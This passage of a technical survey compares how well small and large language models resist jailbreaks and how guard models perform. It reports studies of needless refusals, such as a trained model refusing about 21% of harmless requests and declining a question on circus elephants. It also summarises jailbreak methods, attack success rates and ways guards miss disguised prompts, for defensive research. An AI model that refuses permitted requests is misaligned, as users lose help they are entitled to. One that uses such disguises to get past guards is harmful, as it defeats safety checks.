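The first stage requires all four of the skills described earlier, but the judge in the second stage mainly needs to recognise harm. Bai and colleagues tested this skill by giving models 438 pairs of answers and asking which was more helpful, honest and harmless. Larger models chose correctly more often, and writing out their reasoning improved their accuracy further. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

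Bai and colleagues, however, found that writing a critique before revising improved small models' scores compared with revising directly, but made no noticeable difference for large models. Many of the 52B model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts. Perhaps a critique works partly as a reminder to look for harm, even when its details are wrong. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) defines success as a revision that scores higher than the draft, which is possible even with a poor critique. Bai and colleagues also remark that models sometimes confused critiques with revisions, but they do not mention which sizes did so, so this does not help to locate a size threshold.

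### A replication with 8 billion parameters

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated both stages with Llama 3 8B. Zhang first taught the model to hold a conversation, using a public set of instructions with answers by GPT-4. The model then drafted, criticised and revised answers to harmful prompts from Anthropic's published data, producing 10,000 conversations for training. For the second stage, the resulting model answered prompts twice and GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer, which gave 5,000 preference pairs. Zhang used these pairs for direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. This method needs no separate preference model.

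The attack success rate on HEx-PHI fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary two-turn conversation, fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of this loss came in the second turn, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28, while the first-turn score fell from 6.84 to 6.63. Zhang suggests the model became less helpful because it declined toxic questions. But MT-Bench does not focus on such questions, so another fault may explain more of the loss.

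That fault was repetition. Some outputs ended in a string of near-identical polite sentences wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to the first stage, in which many of the model's revisions contained repeated emojis. The model had learned to repeat emojis and began repeating sentences too. Zhang calls this model collapse, argues that a larger model would have handled the same noise, and concludes that self-improvement emerges with size, as reasoning and mathematical ability do.

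The experiment cannot support that conclusion. Zhang trained no larger model on the same data, so the comparison is with Anthropic's 52B model, which had different training data and a different training method. Zhang also did not remove the emojis and retrain the 8B model, which would have shown whether the problem was the model's size or the emojis in its data. Large models can also pick up verbal habits. When Bai and colleagues trained theirs for too long, it began telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most provocative prompts. A single 8B model is also a weak basis for a claim about small models, because Chacón Menke and Phan found that critiques vary a lot between models of similar size.

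The positive result is also hard to interpret. GPT-4o, rather than the model itself, supplied the preference labels in the second stage. Zhang reports scores only for the starting and finished models, so the results do not show how much of the fall in attack success came from the model's own revisions.

#### Whether this was model collapse

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as a decline in performance as developers train successive generations of models on more and more AI-generated data. In Zhang's experiment, however, the fault appeared after a single round of training on the model's own revisions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of the term, some of which conflict. One looser definition counts any increase in error compared with training on real data alone. Zhang's model might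 meet that definition, but testing this would require training a second model on human-written revisions.

Zhang also uses the term "overfitting", which seems a better description because the model copied an accidental feature of its training examples. The distinction matters because a developer can remove repeated emojis with a simple filter. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly argue that standard practices can avoid several of the most prominent collapse scenarios, although they take the loss of rare kinds of data seriously.

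### Borrowing a stronger model during training

Zhang proposes having a stronger model, such as GPT-3.5, clean the revisions before training. A more common approach is distillation, in which a stronger "teacher" model writes the training examples and a smaller "student" model learns to imitate them. The developer uses the teacher only during training, so the deployer does not have to pay to run it on every query. Developers can train guard models on a larger model's critiques in the same way.

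In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) distilled safety reasoning into three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The teacher, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, received 10,000 harmful prompts with the relevant safety policy and wrote out its reasoning before refusing. The researchers removed the policy from the examples, used Llama Guard 3 to discard harmful answers, and trained the smaller models on the rest.

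The students then reasoned about everything, including harmless questions. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, this kind of training lengthened the 1.5B model's average answer from 29 tokens to 317. Even if a student needs its teacher only during training, each query can therefore still take more compute. To avoid this, the researchers added a second round of training. They found jailbreaks that the original student had failed to refuse, and trained the new student to reason about those but to answer ordinary questions and refuse plainly harmful ones directly. Its HellaSwag answers then averaged 31 tokens.

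Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 42.8% to 6.9% for Qwen2.5 1.5B, from 46.7% to 5.4% for Qwen2.5 3B, and from 32.5% to 3.4% for Llama 3.2 3B. Training on the same harmful prompts with plain refusals left attack success between 12.7% and 23.3%. Scores on general knowledge, common sense and school mathematics fell by at most 1.1 percentage points, and some rose slightly. However, Llama Guard 3 filtered the training data and judged the test answers, so the results would not include any harm that it fails to detect. The main tests also did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests.

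In trials with the 1.5B student, smaller reasoning models made better teachers than larger ones, presumably because the student could follow their reasoning more easily. But a 7B teacher sometimes gave harmful answers itself, and its students did worse even after the researchers filtered those answers out. The teacher therefore seems to need a minimum level of capability in this setting.

### Small models as their own teachers

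Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *ThinkSafe* that much smaller models can write their own training answers if they are told which prompts are harmful and instructed to refuse them. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer for each harmful prompt, and answered harmless prompts normally. The researchers then used Llama Guard 3 to discard unsafe answers and trained the model on the rest, leaving out the instruction to refuse.

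The table compares this method on four sizes of Qwen3 with SafeChain, which uses answers from a much larger DeepSeek model. The first three columns of figures show the share of HarmBench requests that produced harmful answers, and the last three show average accuracy on mathematics and science questions.

| Model | Harm before | Harm, larger teacher | Harm, own answers | Accuracy before | Accuracy, larger teacher | Accuracy, own answers |
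|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 68.4% | 58.6% | 40.4% | 45.0% | 39.9% | 44.0% |
| 1.7B | 52.7% | 47.3% | 28.7% | 64.9% | 60.9% | 64.4% |
| 4B | 38.2% | 43.7% | 9.6% | 74.5% | 73.9% | 77.2% |
| 8B | 35.1% | 41.2% | 9.1% | 76.1% | 78.7% | 78.4% |

Training models on their own answers removed about 41% of the harmful answers at 0.6 billion parameters, 45% at 1.7 billion and 74–75% at the two larger sizes. The larger models benefited more, but even the smallest improved, and it lost only one point of accuracy. This is strong evidence against a general rule that small models cannot improve by training on their own output. Training on the larger teacher's answers was less effective on HarmBench at every size and lowered the two smallest models' accuracy by 4 to 5 points. On an 8B model from another family, however, 1,000 carefully selected teacher-written examples produced better safety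 scores than self-training, but somewhat worse reasoning.

Lee and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why a model's own answers may do less damage to its other abilities. Let *p* be the model's distribution of answers to a prompt, α the share of those answers that the safety filter accepts, and *p*⁺ the distribution of the accepted answers alone. For any target distribution *r* that contains only accepted answers,

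KL(*r* ‖ *p*) = −log α + KL(*r* ‖ *p*⁺),

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is the unavoidable cost of giving up unsafe answers. The second is the extra cost of answering in a way that is foreign to the model, and it is zero only when *r* equals *p*⁺. The instruction to refuse shifts the answers somewhat, so the method does not reach this minimum on harmful prompts. A smaller change also does not guarantee better performance.

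#### How much of this is self-teaching

The models had outside help with the hardest skill, recognising harm. The prompts were already labelled as harmful or harmless, and the guard model that checked the answers had 8 billion parameters, far more than the smallest students. When the researchers left out the instruction and kept only prompts for which all five sampled answers were safe, Qwen3-8B became slightly less safe. This filter mostly selected prompts that the model already handled well.

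Some of the models had also learned from larger ones before the experiment began. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), Qwen3-8B was distilled from a 235B model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes some safety knowledge from earlier training and may fail on a model that has none. Self-training of this kind may bring out ability that the model already acquired from a larger one.

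#### Needless refusals

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, replaced the fixed set of answers with feedback on each token. The student writes an answer, and a frozen copy of the same model, given a hidden instruction to refuse harmful requests, computes how likely it would have been to choose each token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's. The researchers chose the instruction from 30 candidates by measuring how often each one turned an unsafe answer into a safe one, a rate that predicted how safe the student would become.

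The share of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 83.2% to 4.4% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 63.0% to 0.3% for Qwen3-1.7B. The smaller model lost 3.7 points on reasoning and coding, and the larger one gained slightly. But the 1.7B model also went from refusing none of the harmless requests in WildBenign to refusing 20.8%. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, its refusals rose only from 0.4% to 2.9%. If a needless refusal is as bad as a harmful answer, the training does more good than harm once about 25% of requests are harmful, based on WildBenign, or about 4%, based on XSTest. Of these two tests, Lee and colleagues used only XSTest. When Fu and colleagues repeated the *ThinkSafe* method and tested it on WildBenign, the models refused between 7.6% and 27.0% of harmless requests, compared with at most 3.0% for the larger teacher's answers.

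A teacher model that refuses requests can also make its student terse. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on a 4B model that reads images and text, giving the teacher a written constitution as a hidden instruction. The trained model's safety score on one benchmark rose from 68.6% to 99.5%, but judges found its answers more helpful than the original model's only 25% of the time. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and condemned them, whereas the trained model said it couldn't help.

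The researchers fixed this by first training the teacher on a mixture of the small model's ordinary answers and safe answers from frontier models, which the small model had rewritten in its own style. The student then won 81% of the helpfulness comparisons and 78% of the safety comparisons. Without the model's own answers in the mixture, its score on a visual mathematics test fell from 72.7% to 64.6%.

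### How long the protection lasts

The effects of safety training can weaken when a deployer adapts the model to a new task. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a 1.7B model ordinary safety training and then fine-tuned it on harmless school mathematics. The average success rate of attacks on the model rose by 11.6 percentage points. The rise was only 5.0 points when the model had first learned from a teacher model whose developers had built safety into its original training. They did this by rewriting harmful web pages as safe text, refusals or educational articles.

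That teacher also had 1.7 billion parameters and was much weaker overall than its student, averaging 27.4% on three tests of general ability compared with the student's 48.2%. It still improved the safety of Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. A teacher can therefore be useful without being larger or more capable overall, as long as it has the ability the student lacks. But the protection weakened with later training, so a clinic that fine-tunes a safe model on its own records would need to test its safety again.

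## Attack tests across model sizes

An added check has fewer harmful drafts to catch if the model already refuses most harmful requests. For a service under attack, the share of harmful drafts (*h* in the earlier arithmetic) depends on how often a jailbreak gets past the model's own refusals. Studies comparing models of different sizes have produced conflicting results on whether larger models resist jailbreaks better.

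### Twelve models, plain and disguised requests

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, tested twelve models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Each model received 400 plain harmful requests from public test sets, divided equally among five categories such as fraud and cybercrime. It then received the same 400 requests disguised by published jailbreak prompts. An automatic judge counted an attack as successful if the reply really did what the request asked. (The study also varied the city from which requests seemed to come and found no detectable effect.)

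| Model | Plain requests | Disguised requests | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 6.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.8% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 4.8% | 25.4% | 6.8 |
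| Mixtral 8x7B (47B) | 6.0% | 41.0% | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 1.8% | 12.0% | 7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 13.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8% | 9.4% | 5.7 |

Within both the Qwen and Llama families, attack success fell steeply with size. Disguising the attacks added 59.0 percentage points to the success rate for the smallest Qwen model and 10.8 for the largest. Because the models started from different rates, comparing percentage points can make disguise seem to hurt small models far more. Ratios can make the effect seem greater on large models, since a rate of 1.8% can rise 55-fold before it reaches 100%, while a rate of 16% can rise only about sixfold.

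Pal therefore compared odds. If attacks succeed with probability *p*, the odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*). For Qwen2.5 72B, disguise raised the odds from 0.018 to 0.144, a factor of 7.9. The logarithm of this factor is the log-odds shift,

*s* = ln[*p*₂/(1 − *p*₂)] − ln[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates for plain and disguised requests. It lay between 1.7 and 2.9 for all twelve models, with an average of 2.33 for the six small ones and 2.00 for the six large ones. Even this difference may come from the judge. If it missed 10% of successful attacks and wrongly counted 1% of failed ones, error rates that Pal assumed rather than measured, the gap between the averages would shrink from 0.33 to 0.03.

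Disguising the requests raised failure rates by a roughly similar factor for models of every size. Small models failed much more often on disguised requests mainly because they already failed more often on plain ones. The two tests ranked the models in almost the same order, but the plain test greatly understated how often each model would fail when requests were disguised.

Two models break the trend. Phi-3.5-mini had less than half the attack success rate of Llama 3.2 3B, a model of similar size. Mixtral did much worse than the 70B models. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token, and judged by that smaller number, its result fits between those of the 7B and 70B models. However, DeepSeek-V3 has the same kind of design and was among the most robust, so the design alone doesn't explain Mixtral's weakness. Mixtral was also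 the oldest model in the test.

These differences are large compared with what a check can achieve. The capable checker in the earlier example removed 81% of harmful answers. Applied to Qwen2.5 0.5B, it would cut attack success under disguise from 70.8% to 13.5%, still slightly above the 72B model's rate with no check. Even that reduction would require the checker to recognise disguised harm as reliably as plain harm.

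### What else differed between the small and large models

Every model below 8 billion parameters ran on a local machine, with its parameters compressed to four bits each. The larger ones ran on hosted services, whose providers may add their own filters. The two groups also used different rules for picking each next token, which can change how often attacks succeed. Pal did not run any model both ways, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from these differences.

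Compression is probably not the main cause. Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tried three common compression settings on Qwen2.5 models in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* and found that the compression slightly lowered attack success. The exceptions in Pal's results also suggest that hosting doesn't explain everything, because Phi-3.5-mini did well locally and Mixtral did badly on a hosted service. However, Phi-3.5-mini always output the most probable next token, while the locally run Qwen and Llama models sampled partly at random.

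Another problem is that the judge agreed less with a human checker on models that were easier to attack. One person rechecked about 80 replies per model, and agreement ranged from 0.71 for Qwen2.5 0.5B to 0.91 for the best large models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The correlation between agreement and attack success was −0.96. The attack success figures are therefore least certain for the weakest models, and the agreement scores don't show whether the judge counted too many successes or too few.

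### Replies that neither refuse nor comply

Weak models are hard to judge partly because they often produce incoherent replies, which are neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance. A model may misread the request or wander off the subject. In Pal's test, 31.1% of Qwen2.5 0.5B's replies to disguised requests were incoherent, compared with 12.3% at 7 billion parameters and 1.4% at 72 billion. An incoherent reply could also count as a successful attack if it contained harmful fragments.

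Other tests score these nonsensical replies differently, which can make a small model look either vulnerable or safe. Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, noticed that scoring by fixed rules noticeably inflated the attack success of small models by counting unrelated replies as successes, so they switched to a guard model as the judge. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, the main judge had a separate label for confused replies and did not count them as harmful.

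To estimate how much this could matter, Pal subtracted each model's share of incoherent replies from its attack success rate, as though the judge had wrongly counted all of them as successes. The small models other than Phi-3.5-mini still averaged about 40%, against about 16% for the large ones, but the trend among the small models nearly disappeared. Qwen2.5 scored 39.7% at 0.5 billion parameters, 38.9% at 7 billion and 11.2% at 72 billion. The remaining drop is mostly between the 7B and 72B models, where the test also moved from local machines to hosted services. Phi-3.5-mini fell to 16.2%, about level with Llama 3.1 70B at 15.3%. The subtraction is deliberately harsh, so the true pattern probably lies between the two sets of figures.

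Pal also compared the activations for refusals and compliant replies inside two of the models, using 120 pairs. Pal measured the distance between the two groups in units of the spread within each group. In Phi-3.5-mini, this distance fell from 6.78 for plain requests to 3.97 for disguised ones, so the groups stayed far apart. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, it fell from 1.58 to 0.36, so the groups almost merged.

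This could mean that probes work poorly on very small models. However, the analysis separated refusing from complying rather than harmful requests from harmless ones, and a model's activations may distinguish harmful requests even when it doesn't refuse them. The analysis also reduced the activations to two dimensions, which could hide other differences. In addition, one model is more than seven times the size of the other.

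### Tests in which size did not order the models

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found no correlation between size and robustness within six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Robustness differed substantially between families, which they took as a sign that training data and methods matter far more than size.

Pal suggests that the two studies disagree partly because most of the small models in the newer one were much smaller than those in *HarmBench*. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5 fell from 51.2% to 12.6% between 7 and 72 billion parameters, almost exactly the range that *HarmBench* covered. The kind of attack may matter more. Pal used fixed templates, whereas *HarmBench* included attacks optimised by a program against the specific model being tested. A larger model might resist a familiar template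 but not an optimised attack.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* compared seven models across a narrower range of sizes, from 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 250 harmful prompts per model. Mistral-7B complied at least partly with 62.0% of the prompts, Llama 3.2 3B with 30.8%, Phi-4 14B with 20.0% and Llama 3 8B with 17.2%. The rank correlation between size and attack success was fairly strong at −0.64, but with only seven models it could not be distinguished from chance (*p* = 0.12). These results show that a smaller model can be safer than a larger one, but they are weak evidence that size has no effect.

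The ranking also depended on the judge. A second judge, which looked for refusal phrases, ranked Llama 3.1 8B the most vulnerable of the seven models at 40.8%, while the main judge put it at 18.4%. At least 49 of the extra responses that the second judge counted as successful attacks were refusals it missed because they contained curly apostrophes instead of straight ones.

Wang and colleagues tested a much larger sample of models, 59 from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They gave each model 70 harmful questions, asked plainly and under eleven kinds of jailbreak. More than a third of the models complied with over half of the plain questions. Averaged over all the tests, size had almost no correlation with attack success (+0.11), but this average combines two opposite trends. Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge were much better at refusing plain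 requests (a correlation of −0.71 with attack success), but more vulnerable to some of the more complicated attacks, including one spread over several turns of conversation (+0.54).

Some of the weakest models may resist complicated attacks because they do not understand them well enough to comply. Wang and colleagues checked this by scoring how relevant each reply was to the harmful request. The model families that seemed to resist complicated attacks best gave the least relevant replies. Resistance that comes from poor understanding would disappear if the developer made the model more capable without improving its safety training.

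Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe the same effect as a capability threshold. A model below the threshold misreads a disguised request and answers harmlessly, while the attack succeeds on a model above it unless safety training covered that disguise. In their own tests, however, jailbreaks had less effect on the larger models. They raised the rate of unsafe answers by an average of about 21 percentage points for three smaller open-weight models, one of which had 24 billion parameters, but by only 7.57 points across all eight models. This implies that the rate for the five larger models hardly changed on average.

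The benchmark's judge was unreliable when calibrated against human labels: it passed 16.4% of the violating replies and flagged 37.9% of the acceptable ones. At those error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all replies in the main test, but it flagged only 18.65%. Its error rates in the main test must therefore have been different, and they are unknown. Maple and colleagues call the difference between the size classes preliminary.

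Across 13 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, Yi and colleagues found only a slight link between size and safety on plain requests. The link was clearer under jailbreaks, where larger models were safer. Wang and colleagues found the opposite for some jailbreaks. The two studies used mostly different attacks, so whether larger models appear to resist jailbreaks better may depend on which jailbreaks researchers choose.

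### Whether a weak model's compliance is useful

A small model that complies may still give an attacker little of value. Wang and colleagues found that, for most of the less robust model families, the replies counted as successful attacks were highly repetitive. One 1.1B model, asked how to injure people, repeated generic phrases instead of giving details. In the seven-model comparison, the judge rated 29.1% of replies as at least partly harmful, but only 2.6% as giving fully usable harmful content.

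Many tests ignore this difference by design. Mazeika and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to do what it was asked, even if it got the content wrong, so that the score would reflect the model's safety rather than its ability. They made an exception for requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where the reply had to contain the actual text. On those requests, attacks succeeded more often against the largest models, probably because the smaller ones could not recall the passages.

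An attacker who wants expert help also has little reason to jailbreak a weak model, and could instead download a stronger open-weight model and remove its refusals. A high attack success rate on a 1B model is therefore poor evidence that the model makes a skilled attacker more dangerous. That rate matters more to a deployer who is responsible for what the model tells users and whose users can reach it only through an app or website.

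For such a deployer, even an incompetent reply can do harm. Maple and colleagues score whether a reply helps someone carry out a harmful act separately from whether it treats the act as acceptable. A reply that encourages self-harm could hurt a user who is thinking about it, even if the reply contains no instructions. Hate speech and defamation do harm through the text itself, and a small model can write an insult. The objection is therefore strongest for harms that require technical knowledge, and it will weaken as small models become more capable.

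### Separating size from training

Most comparisons across sizes use models that were also trained differently. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, provide a better test by using the same pretraining mixture and safety training for models of 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained twelve models at each size, using three pretraining runs and four orderings of the safety examples for each run. Each model answered each of 3,212 disguised harmful requests 20 times.

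The average share of coherent answers that did not refuse fell from 78.4% at 150 million parameters to 70.3% at 300 million and 49.1% at 1 billion. The smallest models did not consistently refuse any request, while the 1B models always refused 11.6% of them. This is good evidence that size matters among very small models, even when training is the same. Size also seems to matter at least as much in this range as the choice of pretraining text. Across 25 text mixtures at 1 billion parameters, the average ranged from 46.4% to 66.4%, a narrower spread than across the three sizes.

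These percentages are too high, because the judge missed many refusals. An audit lowered the average for the 150 models in the 25-mixture comparison from 52.8% to 27.8%. If the judge missed refusals more often at some sizes than at others, the trend would change too. An answer that does not refuse may also be harmless, particularly if it comes from a 150-million-parameter model.

The same study shows how much chance affects a test of a single model. Two pretraining runs on the same text, followed by the same safety training, produced models that failed on noticeably different prompts. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on another in 67% of cases when the two shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% when they did not. Average failure rates varied less, but a single model's rate was typically about 3.4 points from the average for models trained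 on the same mixture of text. A gap of a few points between two models of different sizes could therefore easily be due to chance, but gaps as large as those between the smallest and largest Qwen models are unlikely to be.

Changing how a model is trained, without changing its size, can have effects just as large. Wang and colleagues compared three 1.5B models distilled from the same family of teachers. Averaged over all their tests, attacks succeeded 28.9% of the time against the model whose training examples lacked safety reasoning, and 6.7% and 1.6% of the time against the two whose examples included it. They also trained three small models against one kind of jailbreak, which lowered average attack success from 58% to 10% but hardly helped against attacks spread over several turns.

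Training can also make models refuse harmful requests less often. In the same study, a 2B model complied with 18.6% of plain harmful requests after training on example answers, and with 45.7% after a further stage of direct preference optimisation. Chang and colleagues saw a similar change in the publicly released versions of OLMo 2 1B, whose non-refusal rate rose from 24.8% to 38.7% after that stage. Wang and colleagues suggest that preference data that rewards helpfulness but has too few examples of refusal may weaken what the model learned earlier.

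No study has held training fixed while varying size from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much of the advantage of large models comes from size itself. Their developers may have put more work into safety training. The comparisons do indicate that small models on average need more help from an added check, but that the amount varies too much between models for a deployer to infer it from the parameter count. The deployer would have to test the particular model with both plain and disguised requests, and read some of the replies to see whether it refused or merely failed to understand. The models with the weakest refusals may also be the hardest to help with a simple measure, since Wang and colleagues found that a safety reminder in the prompt did little for them.

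## Benchmarks of separate guard models

If a small model refuses too little and judges its own drafts badly, the deployer can leave the judging to a guard model trained only for that task. Whether this avoids the capability floor depends on how small a guard can be and still recognise harm, and published test results conflict on this. In one test, the smaller guard in a family scores more than 11 points higher than the larger one, and in another it scores almost 25 points lower. Much of the conflict comes from how the tests count errors. In a test that holds false alarms constant, small guards come fairly close to large ones on the kinds of harm in their training data and do much worse on some other kinds.

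### Training a guard for fixed categories

Most guards work from a fixed list of harm categories, such as violence or fraud, which the developer chooses before training. The developer then gathers examples, labels them and trains a language model to reproduce the labels. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, did this from scratch for the simplest case, with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". They took prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, had a language model answer them with a specified degree of harmful intent, and used another model to score how harmful each answer was, which produced 85,164 labelled conversations. They then attached a classifier to the end of a pretrained model and fine-tuned the model on the labels, so that it outputs the probability that a conversation is unsafe instead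 of predicting the next word. The guard flags a conversation if this probability exceeds a threshold.

Other guards write their verdict as text, and many also name the category. A deployer who needs a category that isn't on the guard's list must retrain the guard or choose one that can read a written policy.

The same experiment shows how much the specialised training contributes. Feng and colleagues also trained the same pretrained models to follow general instructions, without safety examples, and asked them to score conversations from 0 to 100 against a written set of principles. They set every threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations. Google's Gemma 2 9B caught 50.1% of harmful conversations as a general model and 90.8% as a guard. Gemma 2 2B caught none as a general model and 86.6% as a guard. Five of the six general models caught none, including those with 27 and 32 billion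 parameters.

The 9B model sometimes gave very low scores to safe conversations, so the researchers had to set its threshold at a level that few harmful conversations reached. The same problem probably explains the scores of zero, which don't mean that those models were unable to detect harm. Even so, a deployer can't use scores that fail in this way. So on familiar harms, a 2B specialist can supply a judgement that a much larger general model doesn't reliably give.

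### Before the model, after it, or both

A guard placed before the protected model reads only the user's prompt. It can block a harmful request before the model uses any computation on an answer, but it has to predict what the answer would contain. A guard that runs after the model has answered reads both the prompt and the answer, so it has more information, but the user has to wait for it and the model has already used the computation. Deployers can use both.

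*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Llama Guard 2, an 8B guard reading only the prompt, missed a disguised request for a fake news story that would cause panic. Llama 3 70B then replied with a list of steps. The guard detected 71.6% of the prompts that AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak program, produced against Llama 3 70B, again reading only the prompt.

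Their remedy uses the poor safety of very small models. Before the prompt reaches the large model, a model with 125 or 135 million parameters writes 20 quick draft answers. Llama Guard 2 then classifies each draft together with the prompt, and the system blocks the prompt if more than 15% of the drafts are classified as unsafe. The small model doesn't have to judge whether a prompt is harmful, because jailbreaks that work on the large model often work on it too, while harmless prompts rarely lead it to write anything unsafe.

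On prompts from AutoDAN and a second attack program, GCG, the drafts cut the share of attacks that got through by an average of 32.4% compared with the same guard reading prompts alone. The reduction was 57% for GCG but under 8% for AutoDAN. Accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 98%. The design still needs an 8B guard to read the drafts, so it doesn't help a deployer who can't run one. It may also fail on elaborate jailbreaks, because very weak models often answer those with irrelevant text, as the attack tests showed, and such drafts give the guard no useful information.

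Judging an answer can be harder than judging a prompt. When *TRACE* tested 18 guards, their average F1 was 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on final answers and 66.3% on the reasoning that precedes them. The correct label can differ between a prompt and its answer, since a refusal is a safe answer to a harmful prompt. Reasoning is probably the hardest to judge because it can mix harmful detail with arguments against giving it, and developers trained most of these guards only on prompts and answers.

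### Why two tests rank the same guards in opposite orders

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 935 harmful and 510 harmless English prompts. In both families tested in two sizes, Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard 3, the smaller guard did better. On the English and Chinese prompts in *TRACE*, the larger guard did better in both families.

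| Guard | Young: harmful prompts caught | Young: harmless prompts cleared | Young: accuracy | *TRACE*: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 44.9% | 94.3% | 62.4% | 49.4% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 32.2% | 95.9% | 54.7% | 60.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 57.6% | 64.1% | 59.9% | 48.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 48.4% | 73.1% |

Accuracy, like F1, depends on the share of harmful items in the test. About 65% of Young's prompts are harmful, which favors guards that flag a lot. A program that flagged everything would score 64.7%, more than seven of the ten guards. Llama Guard 3 1B got more than a third of the harmless prompts wrong, which would make it unusable in most services, yet it outscored the 8B version. If only 10% of the prompts were harmful and the guards' error rates stayed the same, the 8B guard would be right 89.8% of the time and the 1B guard 63.5%. The 1B guard is more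 accurate only when at least 48% of prompts are harmful.

The mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains less of the ShieldGemma result. The 2B version caught many more harmful prompts than the 9B version and wrongly stopped only slightly more harmless ones, so it stays ahead until the harmful share falls to about 11%. The template of instructions given to each guard may matter more. When Young tried seven templates, the accuracy of ShieldGemma 2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, a wider spread than the 7.7-point gap between the two sizes. Young didn't try the other templates on the 9B version, so a different template could have reversed the order. The accuracy of the best guard in the test, Qwen3Guard 8B, varied by only one point across templates.

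The ShieldGemma scores in *TRACE* are no more reliable. *TRACE* reports far more false alarms than misses for the two guards, whereas Young found the opposite. Because about 57% of the prompts in *TRACE* are unsafe, an F1 of 49.4% with more false alarms than misses would mean that ShieldGemma 2B flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. An error in running the guard or reading its output seems more likely. Flagging every prompt in *TRACE* would give an F1 of about 73%, as high as Llama Guard 3 8B's. Neither *TRACE* nor Young's test is good evidence of how size affects ShieldGemma's performance. For Llama Guard 3, the larger model is the better choice for most uses, although it missed nearly four in five of Young's harmful prompts.

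### Newer guards below one billion parameters

More recent families show much smaller differences between model sizes. In *TRACE*, Qwen3Guard scored 85.5% on prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 88.3% at 4 billion and 88.4% at 8 billion. YuFeng-XGuard scored 88.2% at 0.6 billion and 88.3% at 8 billion. Training matters more than size here, since PolyGuard scored 83.5% at 0.5 billion parameters, 17 points higher than Llama Guard 4 at 12 billion.

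The gap widened again on the models' reasoning. YuFeng-XGuard scored 76.6% at the small size and 84.3% at the large one, while PolyGuard scored 65.9% and 82.6%. The small YuFeng-XGuard may also have had an advantage on the prompts. Several of its developers helped build S-Eval, the source of the harmful prompts in *TRACE*, so those prompts may resemble its training data.

Wang and Li (2025) make the strongest claim for size in *OpenGuardrails*, writing that guards of 4 billion parameters or fewer struggle with ambiguous meaning and disguised attacks, while those of 10 billion or more do better. They don't present a controlled test of this, and their own tables partly contradict it, because the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard performed about as well as the 8-billion one. When they counted its "controversial" label as safe, Qwen3Guard's average F1 on English prompts was 82.7% at 0.6 billion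 parameters, 84.1% at 4 billion and 84.3% at 8 billion.

Wang and Li, who sell guard services, describe their own guard as a 14B model compressed to 3.3 billion parameters. They used quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits but doesn't reduce the number of parameters. The 3.3 billion figure is roughly how many parameters an uncompressed model would have if it took up the same memory. Their guard is therefore evidence that a 14B model can fit on modest hardware, but little evidence of what a 3.3B model can learn.

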